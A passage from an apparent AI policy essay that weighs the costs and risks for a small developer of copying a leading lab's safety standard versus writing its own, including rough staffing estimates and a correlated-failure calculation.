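The rule in the fourth step makes adding safeguards much easier than removing them, so Birch could accumulate old rules that no longer protect anybody. It needs a yearly review at which it can drop a rule if it has evidence that the rule is useless and an outsider agrees. The minimum should also specify how well people must be protected and leave the method open. Otherwise an open-weight developer could satisfy it with a filter that its users switch off.

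### What it costs a small developer

Suppose Birch has twenty employees. It might need 5 working days to write down its own view, 1 to record the version, and 30 for the local check. If Alder revises its standard five times a year and each review takes 4 days, the reviews add 20 days. The total is 56 days, about a quarter of one employee's year, or a little over 1 percent of the company's working time.

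These figures are guesses, and a burst of changes like Anthropic's in early 2026 would raise them. Still, the effort is tiny compared with what full independence would take. EASA took around 20 months to fully review the 737 MAX, even though it had an existing approval to start from.

Finding qualified evaluators may be harder than paying them. A company of twenty probably employs nobody who can judge a test for biological weapons, and the few outsiders who can are in demand. Birch could share a specialist with other small developers, although they would all miss whatever that person misses. If it can't get a competent check, it should leave a wide margin below Alder's threshold, much as the EU's code requires when a developer lacks information about its reference model.

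The middle course can also cost Birch sales. A rival that copies only Alder's minimum can skip the identity checks, and some customers will prefer it for that reason.

### When full independence is worth it

Developers who start from a leader's document tend to examine the same risks the leader did, as EASA did when it first reviewed the 737 MAX. A local check has the same weakness, because it tests whether the copied standard fits and may miss dangers the standard leaves out. A team that starts from scratch might think of those. If Mowshowitz is right that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, followers who meet a minimum based on them may also come to believe they have done enough.

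Developers that use different standards are less likely to all fail at once, a benefit that no single developer sees in its own results. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different ways from the others, even if it fails more often. In the model, if four developers copy Alder and a fifth writes its own standard, all five fail together 3 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.3), compared with 10 percent if all five copy Alder. A second independent developer would lower this to 0.9 percent.

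Few developers will volunteer to set their own standard, because the one that does accepts a 30 percent chance of failure when it could have had 23 percent by following. The obvious candidates are developers that can do better than 30 percent. A company with its own frontier models, security staff and biologists might write a standard that fails only 15 percent of the time, which would make independence safer for it and for everyone else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are much better placed to do this than a company of twenty people. Government bodies such as the UK's AISI can also work out their own thresholds, and they lose no customers if theirs are stricter than Anthropic's.
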